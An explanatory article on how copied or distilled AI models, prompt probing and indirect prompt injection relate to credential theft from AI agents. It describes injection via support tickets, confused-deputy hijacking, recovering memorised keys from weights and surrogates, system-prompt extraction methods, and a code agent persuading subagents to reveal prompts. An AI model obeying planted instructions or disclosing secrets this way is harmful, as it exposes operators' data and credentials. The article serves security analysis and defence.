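# How extracted AI models can lead to credential theft in agent systems

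## What is an extracted model, and where does an agent keep its credentials?

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it call tools and act on other systems, such as a mailbox, a customer database or a company's cloud storage. Those systems require callers to prove who they are, so an agent needs credentials, such as passwords, keys or tokens, to use them. Outsiders have been copying the models that agents run on, in some cases by sending them millions of queries. How much closer does copying a model, or questioning it at length, bring someone to the credentials of the agents that run on it, and to the services those credentials give access to?

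An extracted model alone usually doesn't give attackers an agent's credentials, because these are normally stored outside the model. The copy can still help attackers steal credentials indirectly, and how much it helps depends on where the agent's builders store them.

### The model and the software around it

A language model consists of its weights, which are billions of numbers set during training, and a procedure that uses them to continue a piece of text. Ordinary use does not change the weights, so information specific to the current task has to be supplied as text. The context window is the text the model can take into account at one time. In an agent, it usually contains the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), descriptions of the available tools, the user's message, the model's earlier output, and the results of earlier tool calls.

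Everything else is agent software. It builds the model's input, runs the tools, and holds or fetches the credentials. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, states that "the model never runs anything on its own". A tool call is structured text that names a tool and gives its arguments. The agent software picks that text out of the model's output, carries out the operation (such as a database query or a file write), appends the result to the conversation and sends it all back to the model, which either writes another tool call or finishes. A few tools, including web search, run on Anthropic's servers instead of the customer's, but the model's role is the same. The model receives the description of each tool and the result of each call, but not the code that carries out the call, which is where the credential normally goes.

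Many agents also write and run their own code in an isolated environment called a sandbox, and most keep a log. *Scaling Managed Agents*, Anthropic's engineering post about its hosted agent service, distinguishes the log from the context window. When a conversation grows too long, the software may summarise or drop older material from the window, but the log retains it. A password that appeared once in a tool result can therefore remain in the log long after it has left the context window.

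### Kinds of credential

Credentials differ mainly in how long they last and how much they permit. A password identifies a person and usually permits everything that person may do. An API key is a long random string that a service issues to a program, and it often stays valid until someone revokes it. An access token tends to be more limited. A service issues it after a login or an explicit grant, commonly through a protocol called OAuth, which lets a user authorise a program without giving it a password. The token expires after a set time, often about an hour, and has a scope, the set of actions and resources it permits (reading a calendar, for instance, but not deleting events). So that the user does not have to log in again each time, agent software may also keep a refresh token, which it exchanges for new access tokens. A refresh token is therefore more useful to a thief than an access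 token. Programs that act for no particular person have separate identities, called service accounts, with their own keys or tokens.

Most API keys and access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them. The service cannot tell a thief from the owner by the token alone. CyberScoop described an AI-assisted break-in, investigated by Anthropic, in which the intruders started with a single stolen developer token and had full control of the victim's cloud environment in roughly three hours.

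### What "extraction" covers

People who work on AI security use the word "extraction" for at least three activities, and an attacker gets something quite different from each.

Stealing a model's weights means copying the file that contains them, either by breaking into the servers that store it or with an insider's help, which gives the thief the exact model. Many agents run on open-weight models, whose developers publish the file for download. An attacker targeting one of these agents can download an exact copy of its model, unless the operator has trained it further.

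An attacker can imitate a deployed model with only the access that a customer has. The attacker sends the model many questions, collects the answers and trains another model on them. Engineers call this distillation, and it is also a routine, legitimate way for AI companies to make small, cheap versions of their own models. RAND's *Model Extraction*, a short guide from the US research institute, uses the term "model extraction" only for this method and rates its difficulty as low to moderate. The imitation has different weights from the original but behaves similarly, mostly on the sort of question the attacker asked.

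In probing, the attacker questions a deployed model or agent to learn something its operator meant to keep private, such as the system prompt, the list of tools or strings from the training data. Probing does not copy the model, so it does not produce an extracted model, which is either a set of stolen weights or an imitation.

In practice, attackers combine probing with imitation. Anthropic's *Countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an AI lab that ran more than twelve thousand trial requests, each with a different technique, to find out which would make Claude reveal its reasoning. This is the intermediate text that the model produces before its answer, and Anthropic withholds it from customers. Most of the requests failed, but the lab used the techniques that worked to collect training material in bulk for an imitation model.

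### How much imitation is going on

Imitation is well documented publicly, mainly because the targeted companies have started to publish what they find. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), three Chinese AI companies generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax generated over 13 million of these, Moonshot AI over 3.4 million and DeepSeek over 150,000. They bought access through proxy services, resellers that spread traffic over large networks of accounts and replace each account Anthropic bans. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

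For agents, the topics of those exchanges are more informative than their number. MiniMax targeted agentic coding, tool use and orchestration. Moonshot's targets included agentic reasoning, tool use and the development of computer-use agents. So these companies were partly copying the skill of picking a tool and filling in its arguments, which an attacker would want to study before targeting someone's agent. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

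Later figures were much larger than those from February. By September, Anthropic had attributed campaigns to seven Chinese labs, and more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone. That same month, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese firms, which names six companies and lists "agentic functions" among the capabilities that DeepSeek distilled. Anthropic is both the main source of these claims and a target of the campaigns, and it competes with the firms it accuses. But OpenAI and Google have reported similar attempts against their own models, as Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* recounts.

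It is harder to say whether 16 million or 151 million exchanges are enough to produce a good copy. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from the AI research newsletter Interconnects, calls quantity a crude measure of impact and notes that training on a stronger model's answers sometimes makes the student model worse. Anthropic found in its own experiments that distillation could bring significant gains in areas such as tool use and coding with fewer exchanges than the campaigns had harvested. Both can be true, since a lab may need several failed attempts before one works. Neither shows how closely a copy would match the original's behavior under attack, which is what would matter to a credential thief. Labs may also be getting fewer answers to train on. Early evidence in Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) put the cut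 in harvested data at around 90 to 99 percent.

### A support agent and its four credentials

Suppose an online shop that sells kitchen appliances runs a support agent. The agent has tools to read customers' help desk tickets, read files in one cloud storage folder that holds warranty terms and past invoices, and send email from the shop's support address. A customer named Dana writes that her kettle has stopped working and asks whether the warranty covers it.

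1. The agent software assembles the context window from the system prompt, the three tool descriptions and a line announcing a new ticket. It sends this text to the company that hosts the model. The shop's API key for the model travels in the header of the web request, where the host's servers check it, and stays out of the text that the model processes.
2. The model outputs a request to read the ticket. The agent software looks up its help-desk token, attaches it to a request to the help desk, and adds Dana's message to the context window.
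3. The model outputs a request for the kettle's warranty terms and Dana's invoice. The agent software identifies itself to the storage service as a service account and receives an access token that lasts an hour and permits reading in that one folder. The contents of the two files go into the context window. The token does not.
4. The model writes a reply and outputs a request to email it to Dana. The agent software attaches the mail token, the mail service sends the message, and a confirmation goes into the context window.
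5. The model writes a closing line with no tool call in it, and the loop stops.

| Credential | What it permits | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|
| API key for the model | Sending requests to the hosted model at the shop's expense | Agent software's settings |
| Help-desk token | Reading tickets | Agent software's settings |
| Storage access token | Reading one folder for one hour | Agent software's memory, after the service account obtains it |
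| Mail token | Sending email from the support address to anyone | Agent software's settings |

All four credentials were used without entering the context window, but many agents could be less carefully set up. A developer might paste the help-desk token into the system prompt, or Dana might put her own password in the ticket. If the shop let the agent write and run code, the safety of the credentials would also depend heavily on where that code ran. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes a common arrangement in which the agent and its code execution sit in one container (a packaged environment for running programs), "right next to your credentials". A more cautious builder keeps the tokens in a credential vault, a trusted component that adds the credential to an approved request, so that neither the model nor its code can read it.

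### Why a copy of the model has no keys in it

Suppose an attacker steals the exact weights of the model behind the support agent and runs them on their own computer. Given the same system prompt and tool descriptions, the copy will output much the same request to read a ticket. The request has no effect because the copy isn't connected to a help desk. The attacker can write agent software that sends requests to the shop's real help desk, but the help desk will reject them because the software has no token.

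The shop can replace its mail token every hour without changing the model's weights, so the weights cannot encode the current token. They don't contain the system prompt either, because the agent software sends it with each request. An imitation reveals even less, since it learned only from the original model's answers.

An exception is that a model can memorise the exact text of secrets in its training data. A key left in public code, or in company tickets that an operator used to train its own version of a model, may end up in the weights this way. An attacker who breaks into a server to steal the weights may also find credentials on the same disk, but those come from the server, and the attacker would have had them without touching the model.

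In the imitation campaigns on record, credentials were mostly stolen to gain access to the model, rather than as a result of copying it. Anthropic reports that the proxy services open accounts with stolen API keys, among other things, and use keys belonging to legitimate companies to give the labs access. Moonshot and DeepSeek also quietly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and collected the responses as training material, and some of these requests contained credentials. One Moonshot customer, an engineer at a Chinese state-owned enterprise, exposed live credentials from several major companies this way, and requests that DeepSeek forwarded exposed live credentials for a Russian government database. These credentials came from the customers' requests, not from Claude's weights. But a lab that saves such conversations also stores the credentials in them, and if it trains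 on the conversations without removing the credentials first, its next model may memorise them.

### Stealing a credential, or getting the agent to use it

An attacker who wants the shop's invoices could steal the storage token and read the folder directly. The attacker could also get them without the token by having the support agent read the folder and send the contents on.

A thief with a bearer token can use it from any computer, as fast as the service allows, for everything in its scope, until it expires or someone revokes it. The agent's rules don't restrict the thief, and its logs don't record what the thief does. An attacker who works through the agent can take only the actions its tools offer, only while it is running, and only if the model follows the attacker's instructions. That may still be enough, since the support agent can read invoices and email anyone, which is all an attacker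 needs to steal the invoices.

Attackers usually manipulate a model through indirect prompt injection. They plant instructions in material that the agent will read, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. Against the support agent, the attacker would open a ticket containing an ordinary complaint, followed by text directing the agent to email certain files to an outside address. This can work because the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the ticket all reach the model's context window as one sequence of text. Developers mark which part is which and train models to give the operator's instructions more weight than a stranger's, but this learned tendency is not a hard barrier like a help desk's token check. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, covers both indirect prompt injection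 and the direct kind, in which the user types the hostile instructions. According to the OECD's index of AI policy documents, the taxonomy also covers the security of agents.

The hijacked email looks normal from the mail service's side because the token is genuine and permits sending, and the request comes from the shop's own software. Computer scientists call a program in this situation a confused deputy, meaning that it has legitimate authority and somebody induces it to use that authority on behalf of a person who lacks it. The programmer Norm Hardy coined the term in 1988 to describe a problem with a compiler, a program that translates source code. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory, where it recorded usage statistics. Users could also tell it where to save debugging output. One user named a file in that directory that happened to hold the billing records, and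 the compiler overwrote them, even though the user never had permission to write there. The support agent is in the same position as the compiler, with the added difficulty that it takes instructions in ordinary prose from anyone who can open a ticket.

An injection can also let an attacker steal credentials. In an early version of Anthropic's hosted agent service, code that Claude had written ran in the same container as the credentials. According to Anthropic, an attacker therefore only had to inject instructions that got Claude to read its own environment. With the stolen tokens, the attacker could start new sessions without the original session's restrictions and delegate work to them. Least privilege, which means giving each component only the authority its task needs, limits the harm from both theft and misuse. A credential vault mainly addresses theft, so a hijacked support agent with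 a vault could still email the invoices.

### The routes from model to credential

Memorised secrets are the most direct route to credential theft. If the weights contain a working key, anyone who has them can search for it for as long as they like, and someone with only customer access can try to extract it by probing the model. This threatens the shop only if the key was in the training data and is still valid.

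Probing can also reveal information that helps an attacker but isn't a key. For example, an attacker might learn that the support agent has a mail tool that accepts any address and a storage tool that reads a folder of invoices. This knowledge alone doesn't give the attacker access to anything, but they can use it to decide which instructions to plant in a ticket.

An attacker can also practise on a copy of the model. RAND describes stolen models as possible "training ranges", where attackers look for weaknesses before attacking the original. Someone could test thousands of versions of a hostile ticket on a local surrogate, where neither the shop nor the model's host would see them, and send only the best one. How much this helps depends on whether a ticket that fools the surrogate also fools the real agent, which has a different system prompt and perhaps different weights.

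Finally, the agent software can leak a credential directly, through a log that records it, an error message that includes a web request's header, or a sandbox that runs in the same container where the tokens are stored. An attacker who finds such a leak may not need a copy of the model.

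## Can credentials be recovered from the model itself?

Credentials can sometimes be recovered from a model, but those that researchers have recovered from ordinary models are mostly keys that developers had already exposed in public code. An agent's operator is at greater risk if it has trained a model on its own code, tickets or logs, because those may contain credentials that were never public.

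### How a key ends up in the weights

Programmers often type a key directly into a program and then publish the program without removing the key. In 2025, they exposed 28.6 million new secrets in public commits (saved code changes) on the code-hosting site GitHub, according to *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), a report from GitGuardian, which sells software for finding such secrets. AI companies train models on public code and web pages in bulk, so some of these keys end up in the training data.

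Leon (2025), in *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data*, scanned 400 terabytes of web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many AI developers use for training. His scanner tried each apparent secret on the service it belonged to, and 11,908 still worked. Despite the title, Leon did not examine DeepSeek's training set. Developers usually filter Common Crawl before training on it, and a model doesn't memorise everything that remains.

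Whether the model memorises a particular key depends a lot on how often the key appears in the training text. Training adjusts the model's weights to make each next token (a chunk of a few characters) more probable, so every extra copy of a key pushes the weights in the same direction again. *Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization* (Nie, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier experiments, which found that memorisation increases with model size, repetition and prompt length. In Leon's archive, 63 percent of the working secrets appeared on more than one page, and one key appeared 57,029 times.

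Repetition in the training data probably matters more for memorising keys than for memorising prose. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained models on a million web passages with no duplicates. They then gave each model the first 50 tokens of a passage and checked whether it continued with exactly the next 50. The larger models did so for 0.33 to 8.9 percent of the passages, depending on the model family, so duplication isn't strictly necessary. But the passages that models memorised most consistently were unusually predictable. In *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation*, Catal, Rani and Gall (2025) found much the same for code, where models mostly memorised frequent snippets with little randomness. An API key is almost entirely random, so nothing the model has learned elsewhere helps it predict the next character.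 A model is therefore unlikely to memorise a key that appears once in an enormous training set, and much more likely to memorise one that people have copied onto thousands of pages.

### Real keys and invented ones

Suppose someone gives a code model a line that sets a Google API key, cut off after the first few characters, which are the same in every such key. The model will usually continue with something that looks like a key whether or not it has memorised one, so the right format is no evidence of a leak. An exact match with a real key is very strong evidence, because the rest of the key has more than thirty characters, each with over sixty possible values. With more than 10^50 combinations, no model will produce a real key by luck.

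*Your Code Secret Belongs to Me* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2023) showed that code-completion tools can produce many more plausible keys than real ones. The researchers removed the keys from public files and had two commercial tools fill the gaps. GitHub Copilot produced 2,702 plausible keys, of which the researchers found 200 on GitHub. Amazon's CodeWhisperer produced 129 plausible keys. In limited checks against live services, two keys worked, and both were examples from the documentation of the payment company Stripe.

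Nie and colleagues then studied open models, where a researcher can see the probability the model assigns to each token, and found that these probabilities are quite different for real and invented keys. The first few tokens of a memorised key tend to have low probabilities, since many continuations are possible, but later tokens have probabilities close to 1. At the tenth token, the probability was above 0.9 for all 100 real Google keys they examined, whereas the probabilities for invented keys were scattered. Invented keys also tended to have repetitive patterns.

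The researchers used these differences to steer five open models towards real keys. They recovered 1,076 real secrets from 1,200 partial code files, compared with 230 using Huang and colleagues' method. Much of that gain came from following several possible continuations at once, a standard technique that recovered 845 secrets by itself. Both approaches need the model's token probabilities. An attacker who has stolen the weights or downloaded an open model can read those probabilities directly, but a customer of a commercial model often can't.

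The total of 1,076 overstates the danger. Stripe test keys, which developers use for trial payments, were the most common find, and three of the six types of secret were identifiers that a service normally accepts only together with a second, secret value. When Nie and colleagues tried eight further types, their method produced 1,139 plausible secrets, of which 81 were real, and it found no real ones for five of the types. More fundamentally, neither study demonstrates theft. Both measured what models had memorised rather than what an attacker would gain, because the prompts came from the public files that had contained the keys, and anyone with such a file could have read the key in it.

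### Searching a surrogate for keys

Someone attacking a commercial model usually sees only its text output, and the host may notice thousands of requests for keys. In *Practical Secrets Extraction Against Black-Box LLMs*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) address both problems by training a surrogate to imitate the target as a step towards recovering a credential.

The attacker asks the target model to complete many slightly different versions of ordinary code that calls a service, discards answers that can't be keys, and trains a small open model on the rest. The attacker then uses this small model to generate many candidate keys on their own computer and filters out those that look invented.

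Extracting a key from the surrogate could work better than asking the target directly, because the surrogate combines many of the target's answers. If several answers each get different characters of a key wrong, training strengthens the characters that recur and weakens the errors. The surrogate can't infer the missing half of a private, random key if the target never revealed it, since the target's answers are its only information about the key.

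To measure success, the researchers needed to know which keys a model had seen. They collected 100 valid, privately held keys from each of five providers and put them into code snippets. They then fine-tuned three open models on the snippets, which means continuing a finished model's training on a small set of new examples. The table shows how many keys per 100 they recovered, first by questioning the model directly and then with the better of two surrogates.

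| Fine-tuned model | Average over five providers | Google keys | OpenAI keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 28.0 → 35.0 | 55 → 62 | 4 → 6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 30.0 → 35.0 | 51 → 56 | 10 → 13 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 44.2 → 49.4 | 59 → 65 | 14 → 17 |

The surrogate helped every time, but it added only five to seven keys per hundred on average, and direct questioning recovered most of the recoverable keys. The provider made a much bigger difference than the method. An attacker would also have to sort the real keys from the fakes. Under the most favourable conditions, about 24 percent of the plausible Google keys and about 2 percent of the plausible OpenAI keys were real. Finding one real OpenAI key would mean trying roughly forty candidates, and OpenAI could see the failed attempts.

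These models were unusually likely to memorise keys because every training example contained one. The test prompts were also altered copies of those examples, and for some providers the method worked noticeably better when the alterations were small. For DeepSeek keys, the share of candidates that were real fell from 23 percent with light alterations to 17 percent with heavy ones. An outsider attacking a general-purpose model doesn't know which keys it has memorised or what text surrounded them. The figure of 35 in 100 is therefore not an estimate of the share of GitHub's secrets that an ordinary model would reveal.

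### Six keys from deployed models

Zhao and colleagues also tested three deployed models that they had not trained, and they show six keys that the models returned. Qwen3-27B returned two keys for DeepSeek's service and one for Google's, GPT-Codex 5.3 returned one DeepSeek key, and Claude Haiku 4.5 returned two. The researchers found each key on GitHub. For ethical reasons, they didn't try any of them on the live services.

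The matches are good evidence that commercial models can reproduce real strings from public code, because a model is very unlikely to guess a key by chance. Some of the six keys may have been revoked, and others may have been documentation examples like the two that Huang and colleagues found, so the matches don't establish that any of the keys still worked. The researchers call the six representative but give no success rate for this test, so it's hard to tell how often an attacker would succeed.

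It's also unclear why an attacker would extract the keys from a model, since they were on GitHub, where anyone can search for them without training a surrogate. The model would be useful if the owner had deleted a key from GitHub without revoking it, because the weights would still contain a copy. But matching candidates against GitHub will tend to miss those keys because they are no longer there.

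Keys recovered from a model belong to the people who published them, who may have no connection to the company using the model. Suppose the appliance shop's support agent ran on one of these models. An attacker who extracted a working DeepSeek key could run queries at the expense of the developer who had published it, but the key would not help them reach the shop's invoices, because the shop's help-desk and mail tokens were never in the model's training data. The shop would be exposed only if one of its own programmers had published a key, and that key would be a risk even without the model.

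### What a copy inherits

An exact copy of the weights contains everything the original memorised. An imitation probably contains much less, unless the attacker trained it specifically on answers that contain keys, as Zhao and colleagues did.

In Borkar and colleagues' main experiment, a large "teacher" model memorised 1,955 passages that a small model trained normally on the same data did not. A "student" of the same small size, trained to match the teacher's token probabilities, memorised only 18 of those passages. Students trained on the teacher's generated text inherited 2.7 times as many. That result is more relevant to most outside imitators, who get text without probabilities, but the number is still small.

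Dankers and Raunak (2025), in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, found much stronger inheritance. Their student models saw only the teacher's translations, never the originals it had trained on, yet on one measure they showed 57 percent more memorisation than models of the same size trained on the originals. The difference may be partly due to the task. The student learns from the teacher's translations of the same sentences the teacher trained on, and those inputs are the most likely to bring out memorised text. A company that copies a model's coding skill sends it a wide range of prompts, and its imitation can pick up a key only if the key appears in an answer.

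### When the operator's own secrets are at risk

The shop's credentials may be at risk if it fine-tunes a model on its own code, old tickets or agent logs. Private material tends to contain more credentials than public material. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2 percent of internal code repositories, compared with 5.6 percent of public ones. About 28 percent of the incidents it studied occurred entirely outside code repositories, in places such as collaboration tools. Deleting a key from the current version of a program may not keep it out of the training data, because the repository's history can retain it.

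Zhao and colleagues' controlled experiment bears fairly directly on this situation. They fine-tuned models on keys that had never been public, then recovered 28 to 44% of them simply by asking the models. A real company's data would contain far fewer keys per page, so the rate would probably be lower, but I know of no reason to expect it to be zero.

*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for personal data: fine-tuning on small, specialised datasets may lessen memorisation but doesn't eliminate the risk. The study looked at information that appears only in the input half of a training example. For the shop, that would include a password Dana typed into her ticket, even if the shop trained the model only to write the replies.

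The attacker still needs a way to query the model. If the shop's programmers use the fine-tuned model internally, an outsider would have to steal the weights or get into an employee's account. If the model answers support tickets, anyone who can submit a ticket can try. An attacker can also act before the victim fine-tunes the model. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes how tampered code shipped with an open model can make the model memorise credentials during fine-tuning.

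### Cleaning the data and replacing the keys

The obvious remedy is to remove credentials before training. Scanners are good at finding keys with a fixed format, but passwords, private keys and home-made tokens are harder to find. GitGuardian also could not automatically confirm whether 46 percent of the critical secrets it found were valid. Confirming validity matters less for training than for an investigation, because a company preparing training data can replace every suspicious string with a placeholder, whether or not it works, and the model will lose very little.

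Deduplication reduces the repetition that favours memorisation, but it often works on whole documents or long passages. Leon found one key 57,029 times across 1,871 subdomains. Removing identical pages would leave many copies of that key on pages that differ elsewhere. Software has to search for the key itself to find those copies, so it might as well delete them all.

Any scanner will miss some secrets, but differential privacy can limit what the model learns from them. During training, the software caps how much any single example can change the weights, then adds random noise. A number called epsilon (ε) describes the strength of the resulting guarantee. Apart from a small allowance for failure, adding or removing one example can change the probability of any training outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. That factor is about 2.7 when ε is 1 and about 22,000 when ε is 10, so a large ε provides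 very little formal guarantee. The guarantee is also weaker for a key that appears in many examples.

Catal and colleagues fine-tuned six code models with differential privacy, setting ε to 0.1, 1 and 10. Memorisation fell substantially for every type of snippet they tested, and the models remained about as good at writing code. In the study of personal data, differential privacy sometimes reduced leaks more than other methods did, but the results were unstable and depended heavily on the settings, and the models often became less useful. An operator would have to test the method on their own task.

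Replacing a key, which engineers call rotation, makes any memorised copy useless as long as the service stops accepting the old key. Many owners never do it. Of the secrets GitGuardian confirmed as valid in 2022, 64 percent still worked four years later, partly because teams were afraid of breaking systems that depended on them. Providers can also revoke or replace keys. Leon couldn't realistically contact some 12,000 website owners, so he went to the companies that had issued the most affected keys, and they revoked or replaced several thousand.

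If the shop discovers its help-desk token in a fine-tuning set, it should replace the token before retraining the model, because retraining alone would not affect a copy of the old weights that someone had already taken.

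## What can probing reveal about an agent's tools and connected services?

Probing can reveal which services an agent connects to, what it can do there and which rules it follows. This helps an attacker plan, but it doesn't give them a working credential unless the operator has put one in the text the model reads.

### What the prompt and tool descriptions contain

A model can call a tool correctly only if its prompt explains when and how to use the tool, as *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) notes. The description of the appliance shop's mail tool might consist of a name, a sentence about its purpose and three arguments (recipient, subject and body). The storage tool's description would mention warranty terms and invoices. The system prompt might also require a member of staff to approve any email with more than one recipient.

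An attacker who obtains this text learns which services the shop uses, what the agent can do with them, what format each request needs and when a human must approve a request. Even the approval rule is useful, because an attacker who knows it will write to one address at a time to avoid review. *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, from OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes software security guidance, gives similar examples. A bank chatbot's prompt might include the daily transaction limit, or a prompt might name the type of database behind a tool, which helps an attacker choose a suitable attack.

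In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its widely used programming agent. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that people copied and dissected the code within hours. According to *Inside Claude Code*, the agent has more than 40 tools for tasks such as reading files and running commands. Anthropic said the release exposed no customer data or credentials, so readers could learn how the agent worked without gaining access to anyone's account.

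### When the prompt contains a key

When an operator writes a tool's key into the system prompt, probing that reveals the tool can also reveal the key. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, a training page from a security company, describes the same mistake in a tool definition. In either case, the key is in the context window, and anyone who gets the model to repeat it can use the service.

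An attacker needs an exact copy of a key, whereas a paraphrase of an approval rule is as useful as the original. Most extraction studies measure how close the recovered text is in meaning to the real prompt, so a high score shows that an attacker would understand the agent, but not that they could have copied a key. Still, a model can repeat a string in its context window much more easily than recall one from training, so an attacker who suspects a key is there may do better by asking only for the key.

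It's hard to tell how common this mistake is. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) put API keys and tokens in early versions of their test prompts but later removed them. They explain that the secrets were impractical to extract and "rarely appear in real production system prompts", but give no figures for either claim.

### Getting a prompt out of an agent that hides its work

Many early extraction attacks asked a model to repeat its instructions. In *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested such an attack on 150 system prompts at five levels of complexity, using a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The simplest prompts described a persona in about 100 tokens. Higher levels added output formats, tools, multi-step logic and defences against extraction. The most complex were real prompts from commercial services,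 many of them taken from public collections of leaked prompts and some around 4,000 tokens long.

The attack recovered less of the prompt as complexity increased. A long prompt has many parts, and a single request may return only a summary or a fragment, with no sign of what is missing. The two most complex levels also included defences, so length wasn't the only obstacle in this test.

A model's reasoning and tool calls can mention tool names and rules in passing. Extraction was also harder when the researchers removed both and returned only the final answer. Agents that operate a screen reveal even less, because an outsider may see only their clicks and the text they type.

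Li and colleagues developed a method, ExtraHerO, to deal with both problems. It starts from a template of a typical agent prompt, with blanks for the role, workflow, tools, output format and constraints. One model sends the target questions about one part at a time, while another compares the answers with the template and suggests what to ask next. The questioning stops when the answers add nothing new and changes direction when they seem made up.

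In one example, ExtraHerO targeted a warehouse's inventory bot and recovered the names of its three tools and its reordering rule: if stock falls below ten units, check the demand forecast, and order more if demand is high. The recovered prompt also contained duties that weren't in the original, such as considering supplier reliability and regulatory compliance. A real attacker would have trouble telling which parts the model had made up.

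The researchers then tried ExtraHerO on six agents that operate screens, again with GPT-4o as the underlying model. They displayed their questions on a web page and got each agent to type its answers into a text field there, a form of indirect prompt injection. The table shows how close in meaning the recovered prompts were to the originals, and what share of "structural keywords" they contained. These keywords include tool and argument names, specialist terms and constraints.

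| Agent | Platform | Similarity in meaning (%) | Structural keywords recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileAgent | Phone | 82.5 | 76.9 |
| AppAgent | Phone | 82.5 | 33.3 |
| BrowserUse | Web | 86.2 | 26.7 |
| SeeAct | Web | 78.0 | 4.0 |
| Agent-S | PC | 86.8 | 34.6 |
| UFO | PC | 79.3 | 17.1 |

The keyword figures are more informative than the similarity scores for an attacker who wants to name a particular tool. Earlier methods often scored between 53 and 74 percent on similarity without recovering any keywords, so a similarity of 80 percent is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers attribute the low keyword figure for SeeAct to its very wordy tool descriptions.

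OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, about two and a half years before this study came out, so results may be quite different for agents built on current models.

### How much a recovered prompt helps an attack

Li and colleagues also measured what an attacker gains from the recovered prompt, which they call its adversarial utility:

adversarial utility = attack success rate with the extracted prompt − attack success rate without it

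The follow-up attack on the chatbot succeeded in 13.33 percent of attempts without an extracted prompt and 76.67 percent with the one ExtraHerO recovered, an adversarial utility of about 63 percentage points. The attack succeeded in 70.67 percent of attempts with a prompt recovered by the best earlier extraction method.

The 63-point improvement probably overstates the value of knowing the prompt. The attack without it was a blunt order to ignore previous instructions, while the attack with it combined the extracted text with softer wording. Even the crudest extraction method, which recovered only about 17 percent of the keywords, raised the success rate to 54 percent, so some of the improvement may have come from the new wording. Using the same wording with a prompt from an unrelated service would have tested this. The attack was also very easy, since the chatbot only had to print a set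 phrase.

The agent test was closer to a real hijacking. The researchers used the extracted prompt to find an action that would end the user's task, then displayed a web page instructing the agent to take that action. They report that ExtraHerO improved adversarial utility on agents by an average of 30.5 percent over earlier methods. This probably means percentage points, because the equivalent chatbot figure, 6.0 percent, is the difference between 76.67 and 70.67. The 30.5 figure compares extraction methods and doesn't measure the share of agents that an attacker could hijack.

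The attack did worse on BrowserUse, but the extracted prompt named a tool that an attacker could use to send the agent to a dead-end page instead. Ending a task or opening a useless page disrupts the user's work but doesn't send out any private data, so these results are only weak evidence that an agent would email a customer's invoices to a stranger.

### Using one agent to question another

Zheng and colleagues used a code agent as the attacker. They began by asking Claude Code for its system prompt, which it disclosed immediately. Its subagents, which handle narrower jobs such as searching files, refused the same request until the researchers told Claude Code to try to persuade them.

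The researchers then gave their agent 28 questioning strategies, such as claiming to be an auditor or starting with small requests and working up to larger ones. The agent tracked which strategies worked on each target and also tried ones it had used less. It had up to 20 attempts per model and reportedly succeeded on all 41 commercial models tested, after an average of 2.8 conversational turns.

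The 100 percent success rate depends on a generous definition of success. The researchers didn't have the real prompts for most of the models, so they counted an extraction as successful if a model's answers to different questions had a similarity score of at least 0.7. At a threshold of 0.85, the success rate was 46.3 percent. A model that always describes itself as helpful and honest will also give consistent answers, whatever its prompt contains. The researchers graded 68 percent of the recovered prompts as containing little more than the model's identity and generic guidelines, and only 2 percent as verbatim. Eleven of the models named the wrong company as their developer.

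The comparisons with known prompts are more convincing. The recovered prompt for one Claude Code subagent had a similarity of 0.94 to a version others had taken from the software itself. For five deployed assistants, the average similarity was 0.703, ranging from 0.621 for Cursor's coding agent to 0.872 for Google's Gemini CLI. The researchers could check two of the five against public source code. The Claude Code prompts included the kind of approval rule an attacker would look for, such as a ban on destructive commands unless the user explicitly requests them.

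Simply telling a model to keep its prompt secret had little effect on these similarity scores. Across the four models Zheng and colleagues tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the average fell from 0.719 to 0.676. A much longer instruction that listed known extraction techniques lowered it to 0.587. Li and colleagues had better results with a short instruction on GPT-4o. The share of keywords that ExtraHerO recovered fell from 49.9 to 14.6 percent, but similarity in meaning fell only from 81.4 to 72.6 percent. Such an instruction may therefore protect exact tool names better than the agent's general purpose. Li and colleagues hadn't designed their attack to get around this defence, so an attacker who adapted to it would probably recover more.

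### Reaching the data behind a tool

An attacker can also use an agent's tools to collect the information behind them, without first extracting the system prompt. Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents*, tested this on agents with ten tools each. They targeted one tool at a time, backed by 200 records, with a limit of 200 questions. The attacker saw only the agent's final answers and knew roughly what the target tool did, but not its exact name or arguments.

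Probing through an agent is harder than searching the records directly because the agent may choose a different tool or reduce a detailed question to a generic search term that keeps returning the same records. The researchers' method, ToolSiphon, uses phrases that fit the target tool better than similar tools. To reach new records, it reuses names and other specific details from earlier answers, which the agent is more likely to pass on to the tool intact.

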